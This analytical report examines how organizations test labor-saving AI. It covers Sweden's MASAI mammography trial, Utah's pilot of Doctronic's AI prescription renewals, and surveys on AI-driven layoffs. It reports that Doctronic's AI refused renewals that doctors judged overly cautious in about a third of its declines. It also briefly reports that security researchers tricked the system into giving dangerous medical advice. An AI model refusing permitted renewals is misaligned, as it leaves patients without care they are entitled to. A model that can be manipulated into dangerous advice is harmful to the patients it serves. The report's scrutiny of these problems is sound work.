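Meta has not published a comparison of the risks its reviewing software misses with those people missed before. Radiologists in southern Sweden made that kind of comparison for mammograms, X-ray images of the breast that can show a cancer before a woman feels it. They wanted to spend less time reading these images, so they tested whether AI could safely reduce that time in a randomized trial with almost 106,000 women. Few AI tools in hospitals face a test this demanding. The trial is the best evidence that an organization can set out to save labor and still keep its safety bar high.

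### Two readers for every mammogram

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to screening every 18 to 24 months. Two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in European programs. In Germany they work independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In Skåne, the Swedish region where the trial took place, the second reader can see the first reader's conclusion. If they find something suspicious, they recall the woman for further tests. Two radiologists settle difficult cases in a consensus meeting.

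Double reading takes a lot of time for each additional cancer it finds. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for about every 2,300 second readings. Many countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain double reading easily, and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, points out that the workload is growing as programs invite more age groups.

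Even two readers miss cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these cancers grow quickly and were not yet visible at the screening. But when researchers re-examine the earlier mammograms, they find highly suspicious signs in about 20 to 30 percent of cases. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. Kristina Lång, the radiologist who led the trial, told Live Science that their rate is a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer, which would take far longer to count.

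### How the trial divided the work

The trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), enrolled women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. It used Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical that gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. In earlier studies of old mammograms, 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found by screening were on mammograms that scored 10. Those studies couldn't show what radiologists would do when they saw the scores.

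The hospital's image system randomly assigned each woman to a group after the staff had taken her mammogram, and neither she nor the staff knew which group she was in. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could turn on marks around suspicious spots after looking at the image without them. A radiologist always made the final decision.

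Sixteen radiologists took part, and only those with more than two years of experience could read alone. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read.

The researchers planned a safety check only after 80,000 women, four-fifths of the total, had been screened. They could stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate fell from the usual 5 cancers per 1,000 women to 3. This limit was loose because screening could have missed more than a third of the cancers it normally finds without reaching it. The hospital also monitored the recall rate throughout, which could have given an earlier but cruder warning.

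### More cancers found with fewer readings

At the safety check, published in The Lancet Oncology in 2023 while the trial continued, screening had detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the results supported the claim that detection had not fallen but did not yet show that it had risen.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, The Lancet Digital Health, 2025) reported the results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reported the interval cancers.

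| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have harmed the woman, and treatment would harm her needlessly. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 had not invaded the surrounding tissue. None of the increase came from the low-grade kind that doctors worry most about overtreating.

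The trial mainly tested whether saving all those readings would let more cancers through. No trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal, so researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new one can be and still be acceptable. MASAI's limit, called the non-inferiority margin, was 20 percent more interval cancers than in the control group. The AI group had 12 percent fewer, a ratio of 0.88. Because chance affects such small numbers of cancers, the researchers judged the result by the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, which ran from 0.65 to 1.18. Even the worst value in that range was below the limit of 1.20, so the AI method passed.

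The system passed narrowly, and the same result would have failed if the margin had been 15 percent instead of 20. At the control group's rate, a 20 percent increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Lång and colleagues write that they chose the margin by considering the number of interval cancers together with the reading workload. The wish to save labor therefore influenced the safety bar, since the researchers accepted some risk of additional missed cancers in return for saving reading time. But they chose the margin before they had any results and published it, so anyone who thinks 20 percent is too generous can dispute it. Halving the margin to 10 percent would have required nearly four times as many women in the trial.

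### What the trial leaves open

MASAI did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The confidence interval for the 12 percent fall runs from a 35 percent decrease to an 18 percent increase, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also describes the fall as nonsignificant. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening or never caused harm. The next round of screening should help distinguish between these two possibilities.

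Women in the AI group also gained the AI's help and, in most cases, lost their second reader, so the trial does not show how many cancers AI with two readers would have found. Some programs have tried using the software as a third reader, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which this arrangement did better than ordinary double reading. The trial may have given up some of AI's possible benefit to save labor, although the women were still at least as well off as before.

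All the readings took place at one center, with one brand of mammography machine and one version of one AI product. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience. A less experienced reader working alone might trust a low score too readily, and Lång and colleagues warn that even good readers could come to rely on the system too much over time.

Results from elsewhere are encouraging, but the studies were set up differently. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings after the national program introduced AI, while reading work fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between the groups could account for part of the gain. Pickover (2026), in *AI breast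 cancer screening detects 10% more cases whilst cutting radiologist workload*, reports that another product, Mia, could raise detection in Britain by 10.4 percent. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, advises against averaging the results of MASAI and two other prospective studies because the studies addressed different questions.

Software updates could make the trial's results outdated, as happened with Tessa. The MASAI team planned for this by storing the trial's mammograms, along with what later happened to the women, so that it can test new versions on them. These tests would show whether a new version gives the same cancers lower scores, but not how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

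### Why the bar was high

Device law explains only part of it. Transpara has a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, and US regulatory approval. But according to ScienceBlog, several programs in Sweden and Denmark had adopted AI before MASAI's final results appeared, largely because they lacked staff. The law evidently did not require a trial like this one. Those programs suggest that a staff shortage can speed up a launch much as the wish to save on wages can. The law did influence MASAI's design, because Lång and colleagues saw legal uncertainty about AI reading alone as one more reason to leave the final decision to a radiologist.

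The public screening program made the trial unusually easy to run. It already invited nearly all the women the researchers needed, and only 172 of 106,106 declined to take part. A regional cancer registry recorded diagnoses, so the team could find cancers that appeared long after a clear result without tracking down each woman. Researchers could also count the outcome because a biopsy shows whether a woman has cancer, whereas reasonable people may disagree about whether Klarna's assistant gave a good answer.

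Who ran the trial also mattered. Lång and a colleague read mammograms for it themselves. Swedish cancer charities and public research funds paid for the trial but had no part in its design or analysis, and ScreenPoint provided technical help. Radiologists have an interest in keeping a system that leaves them in charge, so they were perhaps unlikely to test one that did without them. But they had no reason to hide the mistakes of the system they did test, and they knew which mistakes would hurt patients.

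The shortage of readers probably helped most. Nobody had announced layoffs or promised investors a saving, and waiting for results required little extra labor. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 mammograms an hour. At that speed, the 48,444 fewer readings in the AI group saved about 970 hours over 20 months. Using AI for the control group as well would have saved roughly another 50 hours a month, or about a third of one radiologist's working time. The women in that group continued to get the standard service.

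MASAI is weaker evidence about saving on wages than about saving labor in general, because a short-staffed hospital will find other work for any radiologist whose time it saves. The trial shows that a labor-saving system can be tested well. It cannot show how carefully the same hospital would have tested Transpara if it had planned to dismiss half its readers.

Other services could copy more of this trial's design than they might expect. Any company that routes calls or chats through software can assign them at random, as Klarna could have done in its first month. It can decide in advance how many more errors to accept and when to stop. It can also have people who do the work judge the results, and pay an outside group to run the comparison. A cancer registry is harder to replace, although Kaiser's patient records could serve much the same purpose. But a company that wants to cut its payroll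 cannot choose to have a staff shortage instead.

Random assignment also reduces the cost of delay, because the system does half the work during the test. If the deployer in the earlier example could save half of its $400,000 monthly wages during the test, it would test for about 2.8 months instead of 1.6. That calculation ignores harm to the people in the test group, so this approach is reasonable only where a person still checks the system's work, as in MASAI, or where the deployer can easily correct its mistakes.

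### Proposals to let AI read alone

US hospitals usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reading to drop. To save reading labor as MASAI did, a hospital has to let AI read some mammograms alone.

At a panel discussion on March 25, 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's 11 public hospitals, proposed having AI read images first and radiologists look only at those it flagged as abnormal. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that Katz saw a chance of "major savings" on radiologists, whose pay has risen with demand, and a way to offer screening to more women. He asked other hospital executives why they shouldn't push for a change in state rules to let AI read "without a radiologist." Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital group with tight margins, called the idea a game-changer.

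The evidence at the panel came from David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network north of the city that already uses AI on mammograms. He said that for women not at high risk, a negative result is wrong "only about 3 times out of 10,000," and that the AI is better than people. That error rate is less impressive than it sounds. In MASAI's control group, only about 67 women in 10,000 had a cancer that screening found or that appeared before the next screening, so a program that cleared everyone would have been wrong no more often than that.

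Three would still be excellent. But by the same measure, MASAI's two radiologists were wrong about 18 times in 10,000, so Lubarsky probably counted errors over a shorter period, in lower-risk women or in some other way. His figure also doesn't show how many healthy women the system would recall.

MASAI itself provides better evidence for the proposal. Of the roughly 40,000 women in the AI group at the safety check, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7, and the radiologists found only six cancers among them. The table estimates how many cancers would be missed, and how much reading time saved, by removing readers at each level of risk, assuming a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour. Its top row assumes that two readers find about a tenth more cancers than one, roughly as in the older meta-analysis.

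| Reader removed | Readings saved | Cancers missed at screening | Hours saved per missed cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader, scores 1 to 9 (MASAI's method) | 36,815 | 3 or 4 | about 210 |
| Only remaining reader, scores 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 100 |
| Only remaining reader, scores 8 and 9 | 6,351 | 30 | about 4 |

Letting AI clear the lowest scores alone is therefore worth considering. It might even save lives if 100 hours of a radiologist's time could find more than one cancer elsewhere, for example by shortening the wait for women with symptoms. Letting AI clear scores of 8 and 9 would be very hard to defend. These estimates are rough, since six cancers is a small number and radiologists may have caught some of them only because the woman reported a lump. The argument also depends on hospitals using the saved time for patients instead of cutting radiologists' paid hours.

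Chae describes similar results from Norway, where researchers ran a commercial AI model on 30,724 past three-dimensional mammography examinations. Sending only those the model rated high-risk to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70 percent and missed 2.7 percent of the cancers that screening had found. Because the researchers used old records, no woman's care depended on the AI.

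ScreenTrustCAD is the best prospective evidence. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone detected 98 percent as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 93 to 104 percent. Fredrik Strand, the study's senior author, told AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads." However, two radiologists also read every mammogram in that study, and the images the AI flagged went to a consensus meeting. The study tested how well AI picks out suspicious images, which is most of the job, but it did not test a service in which nobody looks at the rest.

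People who want AI to read alone sometimes cite MASAI for more than it tested. In *AI Reads First*, a physician's commentary, Blackstone (2026) uses it to argue against radiologists who want AI to take over their paperwork but not their reading. She is right that missed cancers come from reading, not paperwork. In MASAI, though, the AI read first only in that it scored each mammogram before a person read it. Radiologists also often overruled it, recalling only 39 percent of the women whose mammograms it had placed in its highest-risk category. A program that recalled everyone in that category would have sent many more healthy women for further tests.

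Radiologists reacted angrily to Katz. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately cause "patient harm and death," and that hospitals would happily cut costs at patients' expense if the law let them. Doctors Council (2026), the union for doctors in Katz's hospitals, said technology should strengthen physicians' judgment, not replace it. The critics have jobs to protect, and Suhail's warning does not account for the cancers that radiologists miss. Still, it is fair to ask for more than a single error rate before removing the only person who looks at the image.

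*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing whether AI can replace the second reader. Even if the trial succeeds, one person will still have read each mammogram. Katz's hospitals could collect much of the missing evidence themselves, probably without any change in the rules. They could have AI score every mammogram while radiologists continued to read them all, then follow the women for two years and count the cancers among those the AI would have cleared. The hospitals would have to pay for both the AI and the radiologists throughout, so delay would cost them much more than it cost the Swedish researchers.

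## Prescription renewals without a doctor in Utah

Katz would need New York to change its rules before AI could read mammograms without a radiologist. Utah has already relaxed a comparable rule for prescriptions. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which Doctronic, a New York company, uses AI to renew certain prescriptions. Doctors check the system's decisions at first, but the plan is for it to work without a doctor deciding each case. Because prescribing normally requires a license, Doctronic had to agree on a safety bar with the state.

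Utah did this through a regulatory sandbox, a program in which a regulator waives specific rules for a company for a limited time and supervises that company. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance* mentions earlier agreements for a teenage mental health app and a dental diagnosis tool. Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. For 12 months, extendable once by up to 12 more, the state would not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice or discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber. Either side can end the pilot at any time, for any reason.

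### How a renewal works

A patient verifies their identity online and sends a photo of the pill bottle or label. The software checks it against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. A chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

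The case goes to a doctor if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, or if the answers suggest a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, which it says covers identity checks and retrieving records, and that patients the AI doesn't clear can get a free video visit. Doctronic's video visits normally cost $39.

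The original list had 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as birth control. It excluded controlled substances and injectables. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, says the list also excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but this seems inconsistent with the list itself. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and a heart failure drug, both of which need blood tests for safe use.

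### Who pays for a mistake

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK, "We will take the risk." But state officials found in May that the company's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient renewing three drugs a month would have paid $72 in six months, so their damages would be capped at $200 even if a wrongly renewed blood thinner caused a stroke.

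The state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The agreement also preserves patients' legal remedies, and a court might refuse to enforce the terms. But according to Nonalgorithmic, researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August still found a damages cap and mandatory arbitration. Insurance does little to reduce external harm if patients can't bring the claims it would cover.

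### Evidence from a different task

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study by Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, including both company founders. It compared the AI with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth cases. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent (all but four). Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

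The treatment plans probably matched much more often than the diagnoses because two different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment. The study did not test renewals. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether a drug that someone has taken for years still suits them. Before any patient used its system, Doctronic could have run it on old renewal requests, including ones that doctors had refused, and compared its decisions with the doctors'.

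### The three phases

The pilot was therefore the first real test of the task. The agreement divides it into phases, each with less human oversight than the last:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, afterward |

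The company and the state have since described a stricter first phase. Deseret News (2026) reports that the system must renew at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes, 2,250 in all, before it moves to the second phase. That phase may have become looser, since Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says 10 percent of cases will be checked instead of all of them. The head of the state office can amend the plan in writing, so the safety bar can rise or fall during the pilot.

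The higher number matters because serious mistakes may be rare. If the AI makes one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 renewals, 250 reviews have a 78 percent chance of including none. With 2,250 reviews, the chance falls to about 11 percent, although a fault confined to one drug class could still easily be missed. Reviewing afterward is also riskier for some drugs than others. A week on the wrong blood thinner could be fatal, while a doctor who finds a mistaken renewal of a cholesterol pill a week later can usually just call the patient.

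Doctronic must report every month on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm it learns of. The agreement names the measures for each phase but sets no passing scores, whereas MASAI's researchers fixed the acceptable number of extra missed cancers in advance. Utah's officials will have to decide what is good enough after seeing the results, while Doctronic, which is eager to expand, waits for their decision.

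### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on April 20 to suspend the pilot. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and warned against letting "financial motivations" override patient safety. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) supported the request.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials denied any financial interest in the outcome and noted that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and prompted many changes. The state has since formed a working group with the board.

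Board members argued that every refill calls for a fresh clinical judgment. But as the state pointed out in its memo, covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills of many drugs without asking the prescriber, so it would be unfair to compare the AI with a careful half-hour appointment. The state also conceded that a patient's full history matters most in long-term illness. For example, Surescripts can show that a patient collected their blood pressure pills, but not that their kidneys have started to fail.

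The *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic describe the problem: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." To address this, the memo had Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or take a free video call, but patients could decline both. One reason given in the memo for not going further was that doctors reviewed every renewal in the first phase, a reason that no longer applies once that phase ends.

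The memo also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the drug list, and requiring questions about bleeding, current lab results and regular doctor's visits for patients on certain blood thinners. These proposals followed public comments from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. The commenters could see the problem from the drug list alone, so the state could have raised the safety bar before launch by asking them.

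Outside security researchers also found that they could trick the system behind the service into giving false and dangerous medical advice, and that flaws persisted after they alerted Doctronic, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The state office replied on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and block controlled substances. Doctronic has generally answered critics that doctors oversee every prescription in the first phase. Few patients will try to fool a chatbot, but someone who wants a drug that a doctor would refuse might, and in the third phase a doctor would probably never see the request.

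### Results through September 2026

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Doctronic's better-known figure of 97 percent counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. The second doctor apparently didn't recheck renewals the first had approved, so second opinions could only raise the figure. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged the cases using information the AI had gathered.

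The AI declined to renew in the other 28 percent of cases, and doctors considered 31 percent of those refusals overly cautious. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Renewing all the prescriptions in that 31 percent would raise the approval rate from 72 to about 81 percent. That might well help patients, but the reviews done so far would then apply to an older version of the system, and the agreement has no rule that restarts the count after such a change.

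Later figures come from data that Doctronic gave the state. Nonalgorithmic, citing the Utah radio station KUER, reports 2,317 requests from January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Many of the others may have stopped early, for example because the drug wasn't on the list. Doctors flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, and in those cases both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up more than 2 percent of that group.

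The first phase is meant to catch such cases before they reach a pharmacy, and the company says there have been no adverse events. The 2 percent rate is harder to judge because nobody has published a comparable rate for ordinary refills. The state could measure one by giving its reviewers a mix of AI and doctors' renewals without saying which were which. Ten volunteer clinicians are already reviewing the results for the state and could do this.

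### Whether staged review removes the cost of delay

A staged release lets the deployer start using a system while testing continues, but Utah's version still delays almost all of the labor saving until the third phase. Suppose Doctronic handled 10,000 renewals a month and a doctor needed two minutes to review each. Under the written agreement, reviews would take about 333 hours a month in the first and second phases, then 17 to 33 hours in the third.

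This gives Doctronic a reason both to pass the tests and to press for easier ones. Even if all 2,317 requests had brought in $4 each, its income would have been about $9,300 in nine months, and it was also paying doctors to check the work. Nearly all of the reward comes after the last review. At fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, reaching 2,250 would take nearly three years or more, but the agreement can last only two. Unless many more patients sign up, the state may have to choose between ending the pilot early and accepting less evidence than it promised.

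The labor-cost motive is also less direct here than at Klarna. Doctronic isn't dismissing anyone, and the doctors whose time it saves mostly work at other clinics. Fortune (2026) reported that state officials gave lower costs, fewer missed doses and relief for overstretched doctors as their reasons. Still, Oskowitz told the Associated Press that he hopes AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Replacing doctors' labor could also make a $4 renewal profitable.

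Missed doses are the best argument for starting early. The state's memo cites estimates that 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that failure to take medication is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes people who can't afford the drug.

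After about three months, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases. It could start sooner by using Surescripts' records of when patients collect their medicine to compare gaps in treatment before and after people began using Doctronic. Officials would have a good reason to tolerate some risk if the gaps shrank, but little reason to hurry if they didn't.

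### Expansion in Utah and other states

Utah widened its program in October 2026. According to the nine-class count, Doctronic could not yet have finished its first phase by then. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the involvement of two large health systems. One new pilot lets AI issue first-time prescriptions for acne, but doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state also brought in outside evaluators. This corrects one weakness of the original design, in which Doctronic's own doctors did the checking.

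No other state appears to have copied the renewal scheme yet. Texas and Wyoming have similar programs for waiving rules, Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Another company, UpDoc, is instead seeking FDA authorization for an AI system for heart failure. It has an award of up to $9.2 million from a US health research agency to build the system, according to Pennic's *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026).

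## What surveys and studies show beyond single cases

Most of the deployments described so far became public because someone complained, went to court or ran an unusually good study, so they can't show how often efforts to save on labor come with weak testing. Surveys and large datasets also cover organizations that nobody had a reason to write about. None of them directly measures the wish to save on labor, but several measure things that wish should affect, such as whether staff cuts come before or after a system works.

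### Cuts made before the system works

In December 2025, Davenport and Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide about AI and staffing. They published the results in Harvard Business Review in January 2026 as *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential, Not Its Performance*. Tom's Hardware reports that the companies based most of their changes on what they expected AI to do, with little evidence yet of improvement. About 60 percent had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI. Only 2 percent had made large cuts tied to AI already in use, according to Cheapism.

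The 60 percent includes small cuts, so it isn't comparable to the 2 percent, which counts only large ones. About 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, roughly ten times the share that had made them after implementation.

This is the best evidence that employers often fix the date of staff cuts before they have test results, but it is weaker evidence about the systems themselves. A company that cuts staff in anticipation may not have deployed anything yet, and the remaining staff may just do more work. In that case, the company has lost part of its fallback before it has a system that could fail. Some executives may also have blamed AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Slower hiring can also be sensible, since hiring people the employer doesn't expect to need next year helps neither them nor the employer.

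Estimates of how many employers have cut jobs because of AI depend heavily on whom researchers ask. In the New York Fed's survey, 4 percent of service firms using AI had laid people off because of it. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that 20 percent of the 321 customer service leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner in October 2025 had reduced headcount. Angelo (2026) reports that the share was 80 percent in another Gartner survey, which covered 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Large companies have more jobs to cut and more money for AI, which may explain part of the difference, but the surveys probably also asked different questions.

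In the survey of 350 executives, cutting staff did not correlate with a higher return. One researcher argued in Fortune (2026) that layoffs offset the productivity gains from AI because they turn the remaining employees against it. The researcher's team had compared hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements with company results and millions of employee reviews. If the argument is right, many employers have less to gain from a hasty launch than they think. But managers choose a launch date based on the savings they expect, so disappointing results would change their behavior only after they had learned from them.

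### Who says that employers regret it

Several surveys report that employers regret replacing people with AI and are hiring them back. Most of the sponsors sell services that such a finding would promote. Careerminds, which published *AI-led layoffs* (2026), helps dismissed employees find work. Robert Half, which published *The AI hiring paradox*, is a recruitment agency. SHL, whose survey results Hong (2026) describes in *'AI rebounding'*, sells tests for assessing employees and job candidates.

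| Sponsor | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Careerminds | 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the past year | 68% had rehired for at least a quarter of the roles they cut because of AI |
| Robert Half | About 2,000 US hiring managers | About 3 in 10 had cut roles and later restored them |
| SHL | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | 19% in the US and 13% in the UK said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back |

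SHL's figure can't be literally true of the whole workforce. About 160 million people have jobs in the United States, and 19 percent of them would be around 30 million. US employers publicly attributed 54,836 job cuts to AI in 2025 and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026, according to a count Hong also cites. The survey figure would imply more than 170 times as many people, even though it includes only those whose employers wanted them back. The public count misses many quiet cuts, but hardly enough to explain the difference. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) points out that the respondents were describing their own cases in an online survey, and that the question was about being invited back, not being rehired. Some may have counted a change of duties as being replaced.

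Robert Half's result could describe all employers or only those that cut jobs because of AI, and the narrower reading is more believable. Robert Half states on its own page that 3 in 10 employers eliminated positions after implementing AI and then added them back, which sounds like a share of all employers. Hong gives a similar figure from July, 32 percent, but as a share of the managers whose organizations had cut positions because of AI. If only a fifth of employers had made such cuts, 32 percent of those would be about 6 percent of all employers. HCAMag's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports 34 percent from Robert Half's Canadian survey of 1,365 hiring managers, again counting only employers that had cut jobs.

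Careerminds overstates its own data in a heading that says 75 percent of organizations found that AI layoffs cost more than they saved. According to the text below it, 31 percent lost money after paying to bring roles back, 42 percent broke even and 27 percent came out ahead. The research firm Forrester reports that 55 percent of employers regret AI layoffs, according to The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less*. Forrester's often-quoted claim that half of these layoffs will be reversed is a forecast, not another measurement.

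The reasons employers give are more useful than the totals. In the Careerminds survey, 55 percent said the technology needed more human oversight than they had expected. In Robert Half's July survey, 38 percent of managers who had restored roles gave the same reason, and 40 percent said the jobs required knowledge of the organization that AI couldn't replace. These employers had evidently misjudged how much checking the system would need, and they would probably have learned this from a longer trial alongside the existing staff. But 39 percent of the same managers cited growing demand for their business, as at Commonwealth Bank.

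Regret is also the wrong measure of safety, because it reflects the employer's own losses and leaves out harm to others. These surveys didn't include the same questions for companies that adopted AI without cutting jobs. Those companies may have underestimated the need for oversight just as badly, but still had enough people to provide it.

### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford is the best-known employer to have changed course on AI in 2026. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters in June that the company had mistakenly believed it could bring in AI and still get a high-quality product. Stan (2026), in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*, reports Poon's explanation that experienced engineers had left before passing their knowledge on to the systems. The automated tools then amplified weak information instead of catching design flaws.

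The 350 engineers whom headlines described as rehired include people Ford promoted or hired for the first time. They arrived over three years, according to *Ford realized AI wasn’t capable of taking human jobs years ago* (Rogelberg, 2026). Poon was vague about why the earlier engineers had left, so it isn't clear that Ford dismissed them to save on wages. He said "we didn't pay as much attention as we should have" to their experience. The new group trains junior staff and reprograms the tools, and Ford still calls AI very important to its quality gains.

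Ford had an unusually strong reason to correct the mistake, because by mid-2024 recalls were costing it $4.8 billion a year. If each of the 350 engineers cost $200,000 a year, which is a guess, the whole group would cost $70 million, or about 1.5 percent of what Ford was spending on recalls. A company that pays for its own defects can therefore justify a lot of experienced staff.

In June 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality, up from tenth a year earlier. The company credits a change of culture that gives people a larger role. That may be right, but Ford had just set a record for recalls and was probably trying many improvements at once, and nobody has separated the engineers' contribution from the effects of the other changes.

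### Hospitals that don't check their models

US hospitals give some idea of how common weak testing is for tools that don't replace workers. Many hospitals use predictive models, such as software that estimates which patients are likely to get worse overnight. Most of these models warn doctors and nurses instead of doing their jobs.

Nong and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey in *Health Affairs*. Outsource Accelerator's *AI health tools go untested in many U.S. hospitals* reports that the sample included 2,425 hospitals. About 65 percent used predictive models, most often to forecast how inpatients would do. Of the hospitals using them, 61 percent had checked the models' accuracy on data from their own patients or health system, and 44 percent had checked for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Local checks matter because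 a model trained on one hospital's patients can do worse on another's.

About four in ten hospitals had not checked the accuracy of tools that mostly assist staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that hospitals tested more often if they had higher profit margins, belonged to larger systems or had built their own models. Money and expertise explain this pattern better than a wish to replace staff does, because a hospital that builds a model employs people who know how to test it, while a small rural hospital that gets its model from its records software supplier may have nobody who can.

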